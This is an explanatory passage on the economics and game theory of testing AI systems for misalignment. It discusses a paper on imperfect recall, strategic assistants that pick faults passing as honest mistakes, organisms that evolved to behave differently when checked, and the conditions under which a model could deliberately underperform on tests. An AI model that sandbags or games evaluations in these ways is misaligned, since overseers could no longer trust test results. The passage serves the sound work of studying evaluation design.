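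*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) treats the problem more generally. The tester can't punish the AI or restrict its options, but can simulate the task and hide from the AI whether a task is real. If the tester commits to a testing procedure in advance, testing can both expose a misaligned system and restrain it after release. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), enough tests can achieve either effect to any desired degree. The tester can still expose a misaligned system without committing in advance, or when the AI has partial clues about whether a task is real. Without commitment, however, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall. The claim about partial clues seems more optimistic than the table, perhaps because the clues in the table leave the AI in no doubt.

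Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models. The calculation assumes, for example, that the developer notices every piece of insecure code in a test. If some faults look like honest mistakes or go unnoticed, a strategic assistant can choose those, and extra tests won't restrain it.

### Which models the analysis fits

A model can deliberately fail early items only if it knows the rule that links its results to later tasks and to the verdict. It must also carry information from one item to the next, at least enough to know which stage of the test it has reached, and have a stake in the result or behave as if it had one.

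The last condition can hold without desires or conscious planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast replication in digital organisms by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Training that rewards a model for its results under a fixed testing rule could in principle have a similar effect.

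Evaluators can often prevent a model from carrying information between items by running each item in isolation and leaving earlier results out of the prompt. The model then can't tell whether it is on the first item or the last. A test that puts many items into one long conversation lacks this protection.

Running items separately does not stop a model from underperforming on all of them. The model can make the same choice each time without remembering the other items, as long as it infers from each one that a low score would be useful. The developer knows the rules, remembers every result and wants a particular verdict, even when the model meets none of these three conditions.
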